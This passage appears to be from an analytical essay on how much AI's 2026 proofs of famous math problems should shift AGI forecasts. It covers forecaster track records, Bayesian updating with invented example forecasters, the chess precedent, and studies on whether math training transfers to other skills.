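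Forecasters also judged what would be hard for AI by what is hard for people. Around the end of 2024, Epoch AI interviewed three Fields Medallists and an olympiad expert about automating mathematical research. Tao said that AI was very bad at learning from a failed approach, and that many research areas had only a dozen or so relevant papers to learn from. He thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. Both observations accurately described how mathematicians become good at research, but they turned out to be weak evidence about how soon AI could prove new theorems. His forecast may still prove correct, since people still choose the questions. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans in about ten years. He remembered strong chess players telling him that computers would never understand certain things about chess, and he wasn't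 inclined to trust mathematicians who said the same about mathematics.

### Whether AGI dates must be too late as well

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave that 9%. The superforecasters were further from the truth than the experts on all four AI outcomes in the tournament, which is some reason to think their AGI forecast is also too low and to prefer the experts' figure, or a higher one.

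The errors also extended well beyond mathematics. The AI Digest survey, which was accurate on FrontierMath, was too low on professional cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. It also underestimated AI companies' revenue, so the low forecasts were not limited to academic tests. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low even though half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

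Outside software, however, the tournament's forecasters overestimated progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 (the superforecasters' median) or $3.50 (the experts'), but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes (superforecasters) or 600,000 tonnes (experts) of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 10,000. The forecasters therefore did not have a general habit of underestimating technology. Hydrogen production and carbon capture have little to do with AI, but they depend on factories, materials and investment, as would much of the physical work that HLMI includes.

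Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. In his 2019 argument, Szegedy treated them as already achieved. Yet in 2025 the superforecaster Dan Mayland told FRI that a 7% share by 2027 was too much to expect. He compared the technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy each regulator. His view is only a forecast, and it has no bearing on HLMI, which doesn't depend on adoption.

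The forecasters' track records are also of little help in deciding whose AGI dates to believe. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A person can predict benchmark results well and still misjudge how relevant they are to AGI.

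The reason for the error matters more than its size. If forecasters were wrong about mathematics because they underestimated how fast AI was improving in general, their AGI dates are probably too late. If they were wrong because they thought proving great theorems required general intelligence, correcting that belief gives them no reason to expect AGI sooner. Forecasters made both mistakes. The MMLU and QuALITY results are signs of the first. Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* is an example of the second, as its creator admits to having believed until recently that any AI able to match a team of Fields Medallists would have to be an AGI. In October 2025, traders there gave only a 19% chance that such mathematical skill would arrive before 2030 without AGI.

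Some forecasters had predicted before the autumn that the two milestones would arrive at different times. Jacob Hilton, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that AI would surpass mathematicians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that broad automation would take at least a few years more. In 2026 Hilton wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace in mathematics. Someone who shares his view can expect superhuman mathematics much sooner than before, and broad automation only slightly sooner.

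There is also a risk of correcting the same mistake twice, because forecasters have already revised their dates. The tournament's figures date from 2022. AI researchers moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier over the following year, and many forecasters revised again in November 2026. Mechanical corrections can give absurd dates. Metaculus's median for the Riemann hypothesis was nine years too late, but subtracting nine years from its users' date for general AI, November 2030, gives 2021, which has already passed.

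Christiano wrote in advance that an AI winning olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, although he also called the question mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He added that losing the bet would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. Widening them is easier to defend than changing the median. A forecaster who keeps 2050 as the median date for AGI can still raise the chance of AGI by 2030 from, say, 5% to 12%, and also give more weight to dates late in the century.

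## How much a mathematics result should change an AGI forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of news should change a probability. Let A be the statement that AGI, by the forecaster's preferred definition, arrives by the end of 2030, and let M be the statement that AI solves a landmark mathematical problem by the end of 2026. M came true on 8 September, when OpenAI announced the result reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

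In words, the rule compares how probable M was if AGI is coming by 2030 with how probable M was if it isn't. In symbols, with ¬A for "not A":

P(A | M) = P(M | A) × P(A) / [P(M | A) × P(A) + P(M | ¬A) × P(¬A)]

The bar means "given", so P(A | M) is the chance of AGI by 2030 given that AI has solved the problem. The calculation is shorter with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and we update on the news by multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio, P(M | A) divided by P(M | ¬A).

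The three forecasters in this table are invented. Each gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance before the news.

| P(M given A) | P(M given ¬A) | Likelihood ratio | Overall chance of M beforehand | New forecast for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 3.75 | 12% | 48% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 22% | 27% |
| 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.2 | 1% | 23% |

For the top row, 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.064, and 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.064) is 48%.

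The likelihood ratio, not surprise alone, determines how much a forecast changes. The forecaster in the bottom row was by far the most surprised, at 6.6 bits against 3.0 for the one in the top row, but changed the forecast least. This person thought a landmark proof in 2026 was almost impossible whether or not AGI was close, so the proof is only weak evidence about whether it is.

How surprising a mathematics result is limits how much it can raise an AGI forecast, because the revised forecast, P(A | M), can't be higher than P(A) / P(M). If M had a 50% chance beforehand, the news can at most double a 20% forecast, to 40%. A result that everybody expected can't change the forecast much, and a surprising one may not either. The poor record of the mathematics forecasts therefore shows only that there was room for a large revision.

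The rule also applies when no result appears. Had 2026 ended without a landmark proof, the forecaster in the top row would have had to lower the forecast from 20% to 16%. The two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the old one: 12.4% × 48% + 87.6% × 16% = 20%. A forecaster who would have stayed at 20% without a landmark proof therefore can't consistently raise the forecast after seeing one.

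### What the 80% contains

P(M | ¬A) is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because "no AGI by 2030" covers both AGI in 2031 and no AGI ever. Suppose the forecaster in the top row splits the other 80% equally between AGI from 2031 to 2040 and AGI after 2040 or never. Suppose also that M had a 14% chance in the first case and a 2% chance in the second. The average is 8%, as in the table.

After the news, the probability of AGI by 2030 is again 48%, up from 20%. The probability that it arrives in the 2030s rises from 40% to 45%, and the probability that it arrives later or never falls from 40% to 6%. The probability of AGI by 2040 therefore rises from 60% to 94%, a larger change than the one for 2030.

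Nearly all of that collapse comes from the 2%, which a sceptic would dispute first. Someone who thinks mathematics is easy for machines for reasons that don't apply elsewhere might give M a 14% chance even if AGI never arrives. The chance of AGI by 2040 would then rise much less, to 67%.

### A second famous proof

The Riemann hypothesis was solved ten weeks after Navier–Stokes, but the two results weren't independent evidence about AGI, since whatever made AI good enough for one problem probably helped with the other. Multiplying the odds by 3.75 a second time would take the forecaster in the top row from 48% to 78%. This would be right only if the two results were independent given whether AGI arrives by 2030.

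The second ratio must be calculated with the first result already known. Suppose that in mid-September this forecaster put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of the year at 15% if AGI was coming by 2030 and 12% if it wasn't. The ratio is 1.25, so a proof would raise the forecast from 48% to 54%.

More hints preceded the proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) says that the night before he heard of it, a dinner companion asked him whether a proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. One of the October results had shown that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line on which Riemann conjectured they lie, improving the previous bound of 1/2. Aaronson thinks this result already gave most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

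*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters polled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. So the proof was still a surprise to people who knew about Navier–Stokes, but we can't tell from the 10% forecast how surprising it would have been if AGI were near and how surprising if AGI were far off.

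Aaronson also mentions that, a couple of days before the announcement of the Riemann proof, he told his wife that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself within 12 to 18 months. A forecaster who had already deferred to people like them and then adjusted fully for the proof would probably be counting some of the same evidence twice.

### AGI as the last of several abilities

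HLMI and similar definitions require machines to have every ability on a long list. AGI then arrives when the last of them does. If the abilities arrive at dates T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, the date of AGI is

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

If machine mathematics were due in 2035 and sufficiently good robots in 2045, bringing the mathematics forward to 2026 would leave AGI in 2045.

The dates are uncertain, so suppose that mathematics has a 60% chance of being ready by 2030, all the other requirements for AGI together have a 25% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%. If AI masters mathematics, the 60% becomes 100% and the AGI forecast rises to 25%. Further mathematical results can't raise it above that.

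An AGI forecast of 25% is too high even after a famous proof, because "mastering mathematics" here means doing the whole job at least as well as people do, and the systems of autumn 2026 still failed on most of the open problems they tried. If the proof raises the chance of full mastery by 2030 from 60% to 90%, the AGI forecast becomes 22.5%.

How much a forecaster should revise an AGI forecast depends on how much they had doubted that AI could produce the mathematics. A forecaster who gave the mathematics a 10% chance and everything else AGI requires a 25% chance would go from 2.5% to 25%, a tenfold rise. One who gave the mathematics a 90% chance would go from 22.5% to 25%. The first had looked like an AGI sceptic and the second like a moderate, but their forecasts now match because they had disagreed only about mathematics. By this logic, the AI researchers who told AI Impacts that research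 mathematics would be among the last tasks AI could do had more reason than most to revise their forecasts.

The probability of "everything else" can be low even if no single ability looks hard. If five independent abilities each have a 76% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all five do is about 25%. If AI also mastered one of the five, the forecast would rise from 25% to 33%.

### What correlation does to the ceiling

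Independence is the weak point of that model. Suppose instead that AI progress in general is either fast or slow, with a 50% chance of each:

- if progress is fast, mathematics has a 90% chance by 2030 and everything else 45%
- if progress is slow, mathematics has a 30% chance and everything else 5%

The overall chances are still 60% for mathematics and 25% for everything else AGI needs. But AI mastering mathematics is now also evidence that progress is fast, and raises the chance of fast progress from 50% to 75%. The chance of everything else is then 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 5% = 35%. With mathematics already mastered, that is also the chance of AGI, which is above the old ceiling of 25%.

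An early success is stronger evidence of fast progress than a success at any time before 2030. If AI had a 20% chance of producing research mathematics by 2026 in the fast case and a 2% chance in the slow one, success in 2026 would raise the probability of fast progress to 91% and of AGI by 2030 to 41%.

If mastery of mathematics is strongly enough correlated with the other abilities AGI requires, there is no fixed limit on how much it should raise an AGI forecast. For example, if mathematics and those other abilities each had a 25% chance and were certain to arrive together, mastering mathematics would raise the probability of AGI from 25% to 100%.

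But forecasters who think abilities are correlated should have started with a higher probability of AGI. In the fast-or-slow example, that probability is 21% before any news, compared with 15% under independence. Part of a large update after a theorem may therefore come from the forecaster noticing that abilities tend to arrive together, which was equally true the year before.

Progress in mathematics could also be negatively correlated with progress in other fields. If AI companies improved their systems' mathematics by taking researchers and chips away from other work, success in mathematics would be a reason to lower the forecast for other abilities. That seems unlikely to be the main effect, but only AI's record across different fields can settle how closely the abilities are correlated.

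### Three ways the two milestones could be linked

An AI-generated theorem might be evidence about AGI for three different reasons. Great mathematics might require general intelligence. Both might have a common cause, such as larger models and better training. Or mathematical ability might help produce AGI, because designing better AI draws on similar skills.

If great mathematics requires general intelligence, a system without it could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. P(M | ¬A) would then be close to zero, and a proof by an AI system should raise the AGI forecast to nearly 100%.

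If the link is a common cause, the proof is only evidence about that cause, and a forecaster who already knows about the cause from elsewhere learns little. In the fast-or-slow example, someone certain that progress is fast starts at 0.90 × 45% = 40.5% for AGI, and the proof raises that only to 45%. By November 2026 forecasters had plenty of other evidence about the general pace of progress, so a well-informed person had good reason to react less to the proof than a casual newspaper reader.

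If mathematics helps to produce AGI, even a forecaster who knew the exact pace of progress should raise the forecast, because there is now a new tool for building the missing abilities. Williams suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation needed to make models more capable, but says nobody knows for sure whether the breakthrough foreshadows faster progress. Forecasters can find out by looking at AI research itself, because a theorem shows at most that the skill exists, and the skill can speed up progress only if companies use it on AI.

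People often confuse two claims about an AI that can do research mathematics. One is that it can already do anything, because research mathematics requires general intelligence. The other is that it will soon build an AI that can do anything, which could be true even if the first claim is false.

### The chess precedent

The idea that a great intellectual feat requires general intelligence has already proved wrong once, in chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any chess programs that could beat anyone would have to be "programs of general intelligence", and might say they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Kasparov won, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis still judged, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, that events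 had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's speculation. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later.

Deep Blue worked by searching. For each legal move, it considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps, then scored the resulting positions. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), which reprints part of a magazine profile of Hofstadter, says it could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could look at only a few dozen before choosing a move. Davis pointed out that the machine could not even determine whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

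Davis also agreed with Hofstadter about the importance of abstraction. Kasparov had won the first match by stepping outside the game to work out where the machine was weak, then exploiting that. Davis argued that a reasoner with this power of abstraction is immeasurably more capable than one without it, whoever wins at chess. That may well be true, but Hofstadter's prediction depended on a different claim, that nothing could play unbeatable chess without such a power, and Deep Blue refuted it. People use their general intelligence to play chess, but it was a mistake to infer that a machine would have to.

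Hofstadter later said, as The Dish quotes him, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" This was the correct response, even though it can look like moving the goalposts. He had to give up either the belief that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence or the belief that unbeatable chess required it, and since everybody could see how Deep Blue worked, it made sense to give up the second.

Mathematicians had a similar belief about the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reports that during a coffee break at a Harvard workshop in October 2024, several participants agreed that they didn't care whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem. When the reporter asked whether that included the Riemann hypothesis, Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that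 mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Two years later, Sutherland was running a proof checker on Claude's work.

Sutherland's remark was a joke over coffee, with no date or probability. It is consistent with both the causal link and the requirement. If he meant that only an AGI could prove the hypothesis, then either Claude is an AGI or he was wrong. Nobody has shown that Claude meets the HLMI definition or LEAP's, so the strong version of the requirement looks false for mathematics too. A weaker version could still be true, in which a proof like this requires much of general intelligence but not all of it.

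The Riemann hypothesis's place in AI folklore adds little to what a proof would imply about AGI. Williams recalls that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The story illustrates the danger of a harmless-sounding goal, but it doesn't imply that only a superintelligence could find a proof.

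Chess is an imperfect precedent for two reasons. First, search worked so well in chess because a player always chooses from a short list of legal moves. Terence Tao said in a March 2026 interview, quoted by Williams, that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that solving one takes a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Second, Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models behind the autumn's proofs can also explain the rules of chess, write software and discuss poetry. That breadth is important for AGI, but it was obvious long before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so forecasts made before the proof should already have accounted for it. The proof showed that the models had become extremely good at one of the many things they do.

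How difficult a task is for people does not indicate how many other abilities a machine needs to do it, as chess showed. This holds even if Yates is right to call mathematics "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

Deep Blue's narrowness is a reason to use a smaller likelihood ratio for mathematics than Hofstadter would have used in 1979, but it doesn't show that the ratio is 1. If that narrowness were a reason to dismiss every later success, no achievement could count as a sign of AGI until AGI had arrived.

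### Whether the problem was easier than expected

Success depends on both the solver's skill and the problem's difficulty, so a surprising success by an AI is a reason to raise our estimate of its skill and lower our estimate of the problem's difficulty. After the announcement, somebody on X suggested that if AI had solved the problem "sooner than we expected", then perhaps "the problem was easier than expected". This is partly right, though Häggström, who reports the exchange, regards it as mostly "cope".

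How to divide the revision depends on how uncertain each was. Put skill and difficulty on one scale, and suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about each follows a bell curve, independently of the other. The forecaster expected difficulty to exceed skill by 10 points and then learns that they are equal. The share of the 10 points that goes to skill is

σ²(skill) / [σ²(skill) + σ²(difficulty)],

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how unsure the forecaster was. If σ was 3 for skill and 4 for difficulty, the estimate of skill goes up by 3.6 points and the estimate of difficulty comes down by 6.4. If the forecaster had been nearly sure of the difficulty, with σ equal to 1, skill would go up by 9.

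So it matters how well anyone knew the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis, and it seems nobody knew it very well. Scientific American reported, before the proof, that hardly anyone in the field was working on it. James Maynard of Oxford said he had no good idea how to start, although he and Larry Guth had recently made the biggest advance on the subject in decades, a slight improvement to an old bound. Mathematicians prefer problems they might make progress on. The hypothesis stood open for 167 years, but mathematicians did not work on it steadily throughout that time, so its age is weaker evidence of difficulty than it sounds.

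There may also be a human proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Williams says Masullo wrote it without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, one person working alone will have reached the same theorem at about the same time, and the result should be attributed much more to the problem having been easier than its reputation. Failure to repair it would be little evidence that the problem was hard, since a great many attempts have failed.

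On the other side, OpenAI's agents tried the Riemann hypothesis in September and failed, so it wasn't easy for them. Misjudged difficulty can explain one solved problem, but the explanation is strained when AI has also solved Navier–Stokes as officially stated and hundreds of less famous problems. This argument still has some force, but selection weakens it, because OpenAI tried thousands of problems and the ones its model solved were presumably easier than the rest.

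Nate Soares granted the point but answered that better AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected, so the case for a shorter timeline remains. If people overestimated the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis because they judge difficulty by what humans find hard, they may have overestimated the remaining obstacles to AGI for the same reason. AGI would then be closer than expected even if AI were no more skilled than anyone thought.

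Soares's reply works only if the same mistake inflated both estimates, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. Hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis, so a feasible route could have gone unnoticed for decades. But a large and very well-funded industry is looking for better AI algorithms, and it has probably found most of the easy-to-find ones. The reply therefore gives some reason to widen the error bars on an AGI forecast, but less reason to expect a breakthrough in any particular year.

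### Forecasts that connect mathematics with AGI

Judging how much to update would be easier if forecasters had written down in advance how AI solving a famous problem would change their AGI forecasts, but no published example has been found. The nearest is Paul Christiano's statement that AI winning olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That moves the odds from 1:3 to about 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. His statement was about a contest for school students, and he gave no corresponding number for research mathematics.

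Separate forecasts for the two milestones, such as Metaculus's forecasts for the Millennium problems and for general AI, don't determine how likely one is if the other is reached. In the earlier illustration, with 60% for mathematics and 25% for everything else, the chance of everything else given mathematics could be anything from 0% to 42%, depending on how the two are related.

In FRI's interview, the superforecaster Dan Mayland used his expectations about AGI to forecast the mathematics. Anyone who reasons this way must also accept the reverse inference, that a mathematics result should change the AGI forecast. The invented numbers that illustrated his method earlier were a 70% chance of powerful AI by 2040, a 95% chance of a solution if it arrives and a 45% chance if it doesn't. With those numbers, learning that AI had solved the problem by 2040 would raise the chance of powerful AI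 from 70% to 83%. The rise is modest because the problem had a good chance of being solved even without powerful AI.

Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasts of AGI that are conditional on different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. They also want governments to agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider a long timeline. Their two examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Both would contribute more directly to AGI than any theorem would.

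It is too late to get a forecast for 2026 that is free of hindsight. Forecasters now know that a landmark proof happened, so they will find it hard not to overstate how likely it had seemed in a world without AGI. For the next milestone, they could still estimate the chance of AGI by 2030 if AI settles P versus NP before 2028, and the chance if it doesn't.

Even then, a mathematics question might not bring people closer together. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding useful indicators of distant events, has a language model look for questions whose answers would make two disagreeing forecasters more likely to agree. M moved the first two forecasters in the table apart. Both had AGI at 20% beforehand, and one is now at 48% and the other at 27%, because they had always disagreed about the link between mathematics and AGI, but this hadn't shown in their forecasts before M. A more useful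 question for them would be about the link itself, such as whether the systems that prove famous theorems also become reliable, within a year or so, at work that no program can grade.

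## Whether skill in mathematics goes with skill elsewhere

Many people infer general progress from mathematical progress because they think both have a common cause. Written out, their argument has three premises:

1. The systems that prove new theorems are general-purpose models.
2. The methods that made them good at mathematics are not specific to mathematics.
3. What a model learns from mathematics helps it with other work.

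The conclusion is that when AI gets much better at mathematics, it is probably getting better at most other things too.

The argument can hold without the third premise. A company could train one model on mathematics, law and chemistry by the same method, with separate exercises for each, and improve it at all three even if practice in one never helped with the others. But the company would then need good exercises for every field that AGI requires. If the third premise is true, the model would improve somewhat in other fields without separate exercises for them.

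### From AlphaProof to general models

In 2024 the best mathematical AI was a specialist. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean and learned through a form of reinforcement learning that the company had developed for chess and Go. At that year's olympiad, people had to translate the problems into Lean for it, and it took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get nine hours in all. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, did the geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Neither system could do anything else, so the result was about as much evidence for AGI as Deep Blue's success at chess had been.

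The gold medals of 2025 went to language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit. Noam Brown, one of the three people behind OpenAI's model, recalls in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that developers were still using grade-school problems as a standard test for new models in 2024. Google's entry was a version of its general model, Gemini. Google said it had trained this version on extra theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems.

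OpenAI (2026) said that it had used a new general-purpose reasoning model for the unit distance problem in May 2026. It said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built it a procedure for searching through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a language model trained for general reasoning, though the magazine presumably got this from the company.

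A "general-purpose" model can still have trained heavily on mathematics. OpenAI's announcement includes an abridged record of the model's reasoning and a chart of how often it solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. It omits the model's size, its training data and, most importantly for outsiders, the share of mathematics in its reinforcement learning. OpenAI credits the Navier–Stokes proof to "an internal OpenAI system". According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), the company called the model behind it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. The model was unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had improved as much at anything else.

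The first premise is therefore true of the models, but less clearly true of the whole systems. The Navier–Stokes effort used thousands of agents, the Riemann proof used Lean and the help of an expert number theorist, and ProofCouncil's harness beat GPT-6 Astra working alone. A general model that needs this much help to do its best mathematics may need as much in other fields, few of which have a tool that checks work the way Lean checks proofs.

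### Bubeck's case and "AGI time"

Sébastien Bubeck, a former Princeton professor who now works at OpenAI, argued for the second and third premises in *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an April 2026 episode of the OpenAI Podcast. He appeared with Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who had recently joined the company.

On the second premise, the pair said that OpenAI does nothing very special for mathematics, that its training techniques are "very general", and that they expect similar progress in all the sciences. They said the progress shows first in mathematics partly because it is so easy to measure there. They are in a position to know, but they also work for a company that sells general-purpose models. When the host asked what had changed in the middle of 2025, they said that a lot of research had come together and that no single element explained the change.

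Ryu says that before he joined, he used to test ChatGPT on everyday problems, such as splitting the costs of a camping trip among three friends, or finding a good time for a call between Korea, Paris and California. He says the models still couldn't do these in early 2025. Then, quite suddenly, they could do olympiad problems, and after that research. If he remembers correctly, whatever improved the proofs also improved the answers to everyday problems, as a general method would. But splitting a bill is also a short problem with one right answer, so it is still close to mathematics.

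Bubeck argues that skill in mathematics would transfer to other fields. A hard problem can take days, weeks or years of thought, and one mistake ruins the whole proof. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, an argument of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being right throughout, and even at 99.9% the chance is only 90%. A model that proves long theorems must therefore be extremely careful or good at finding and repairing its own mistakes, and either ability would be valuable in biology or engineering. He compares this with schools, which teach mathematics to many children who will never use it because it trains them to think logically.

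He measures progress in what he calls "AGI time", the length of human thinking that an AI can imitate. Two years earlier, he said, models could imitate a high school student thinking for a few minutes. By April 2026 they could imitate a researcher thinking for several days, perhaps a week, and OpenAI wanted to extend this to weeks and months.

Bubeck said OpenAI was "hoping" the self-correction would generalise, and offered no measurements. His comparison with schools is plausible, and *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites neuroscience research to support the same claim about people. But a child who learns algebra already knows a lot about people, physical objects and everyday plans, and can apply a new habit of careful thought to all of it. Researchers can test whether a language model does the same by training one on mathematics alone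 and seeing what else improves.

### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first examined more than 20 publicly available models that others had already trained to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other tasks. The training method was the best predictor of whether a model's gains carried over.

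To test this, they took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own solutions and was rewarded when its final answer was right. Reinforcement learning transferred much better to other tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the original model scored 29.7%, the fine-tuned copy 21.9% and the reinforcement learning copy 40.6%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the scores were 69.2%, 42.3% and 70.0%, in the same order.

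Their analysis of the wording somewhat supports Bubeck's idea. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", and a habit of stopping to write "but" could help with almost any task. Imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. They trained both models on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and the training favoured answers that scored above the average for their problem. The table gives percentage scores before and after mathematics-only reinforcement learning.

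| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
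| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The largest gains outside mathematics are the least reliable. Both teams started from the same Qwen model, but it scored 10.7% on the planning test in one laboratory and 54.3% in the other. Most of the apparent 55-point gain in the first column probably comes from how that team prompted or graded the untrained model. The gain on the conversation test may have a similar cause, because an untrained model can lose marks for answering in the wrong format. The gains in programming and science are smaller but more credible, because the two teams' starting scores for Qwen agree.

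Cheng and colleagues ran 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight tests. On using software tools, for example, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. The median change was about +2 points for Qwen and −1 for Gemma. The Gemma result is a weak test of transfer because Gemma hardly improved at mathematics.

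Another version of Qwen was trained on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems. Mathematics alone had raised Qwen's score on CodeContests, a test of competitive programming, from 21.0% to 23.6%. Adding the programming problems raised it to 30.2%. A modest amount of direct training therefore improved programming far more than a great deal of mathematics did. The mixture also raised the AIME score from 33.1% to 46.2%, so training on programming can improve mathematics too.

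### Why transfer is so uneven

Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation. They compared the strategies Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the untrained model used three approaches, with binary search in half of its answers, while the trained model used binary search in all 16.

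This suggests that reinforcement learning changes which of its methods a model prefers, more than it supplies new ones. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, where a suitable strategy always produces the right answer, the chance of success on a new task after training is

P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured).

Both probabilities refer to the untrained model. "Favoured" strategies are those that the mathematics training rewarded most on similar problems, and "suitable" strategies are those that work on the new task. Suppose the untrained model used four strategies, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the mathematics training favoured A and C. If the new task needs A, the chance of success rises from 40% to 40/60, or 67%. If it needs D, the chance falls from 10% to zero. The effect of the training therefore depends on both the new task and what the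 model could already do.

Tests with repeated attempts gave similar results. Mathematics training raised Qwen's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at the first attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 90% of them at least once and the trained one only 83%. The theory doesn't explain everything, since about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers. Some of those strategies may have been in the original model but too rare to appear in 16 tries. Training also doesn't always lower the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the untrained Qwen solved only 4% of the time, mathematics training raised that share from 34% to 51%.

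Effects were also mixed in other experiments. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports a study in which training on mathematics alone raised performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% and lowered it on programming by 3.23%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems at a time from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on another subject was more likely to disturb the model's performance in mathematics and science than in logic and puzzles.

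So the third premise is partly true. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often helps with other problems that need step-by-step reasoning, but usually by much less than it helps with mathematics, and it can make a model worse at something else. But these models were tiny compared with those of 2026, and the training runs were short. A frontier model that practises on thousands of kinds of task may have learned habits that work nearly everywhere. Only the AI companies could test this at full scale, and they have no need to, because they can train on everything they care about.

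### A single scale for many benchmarks

Another test of the connection is whether models that are good at mathematics are also good at other things. Epoch AI has the largest collection of evidence on this, and summarises it in the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which works rather like the systems chess websites use to rate both players and puzzles.

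Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

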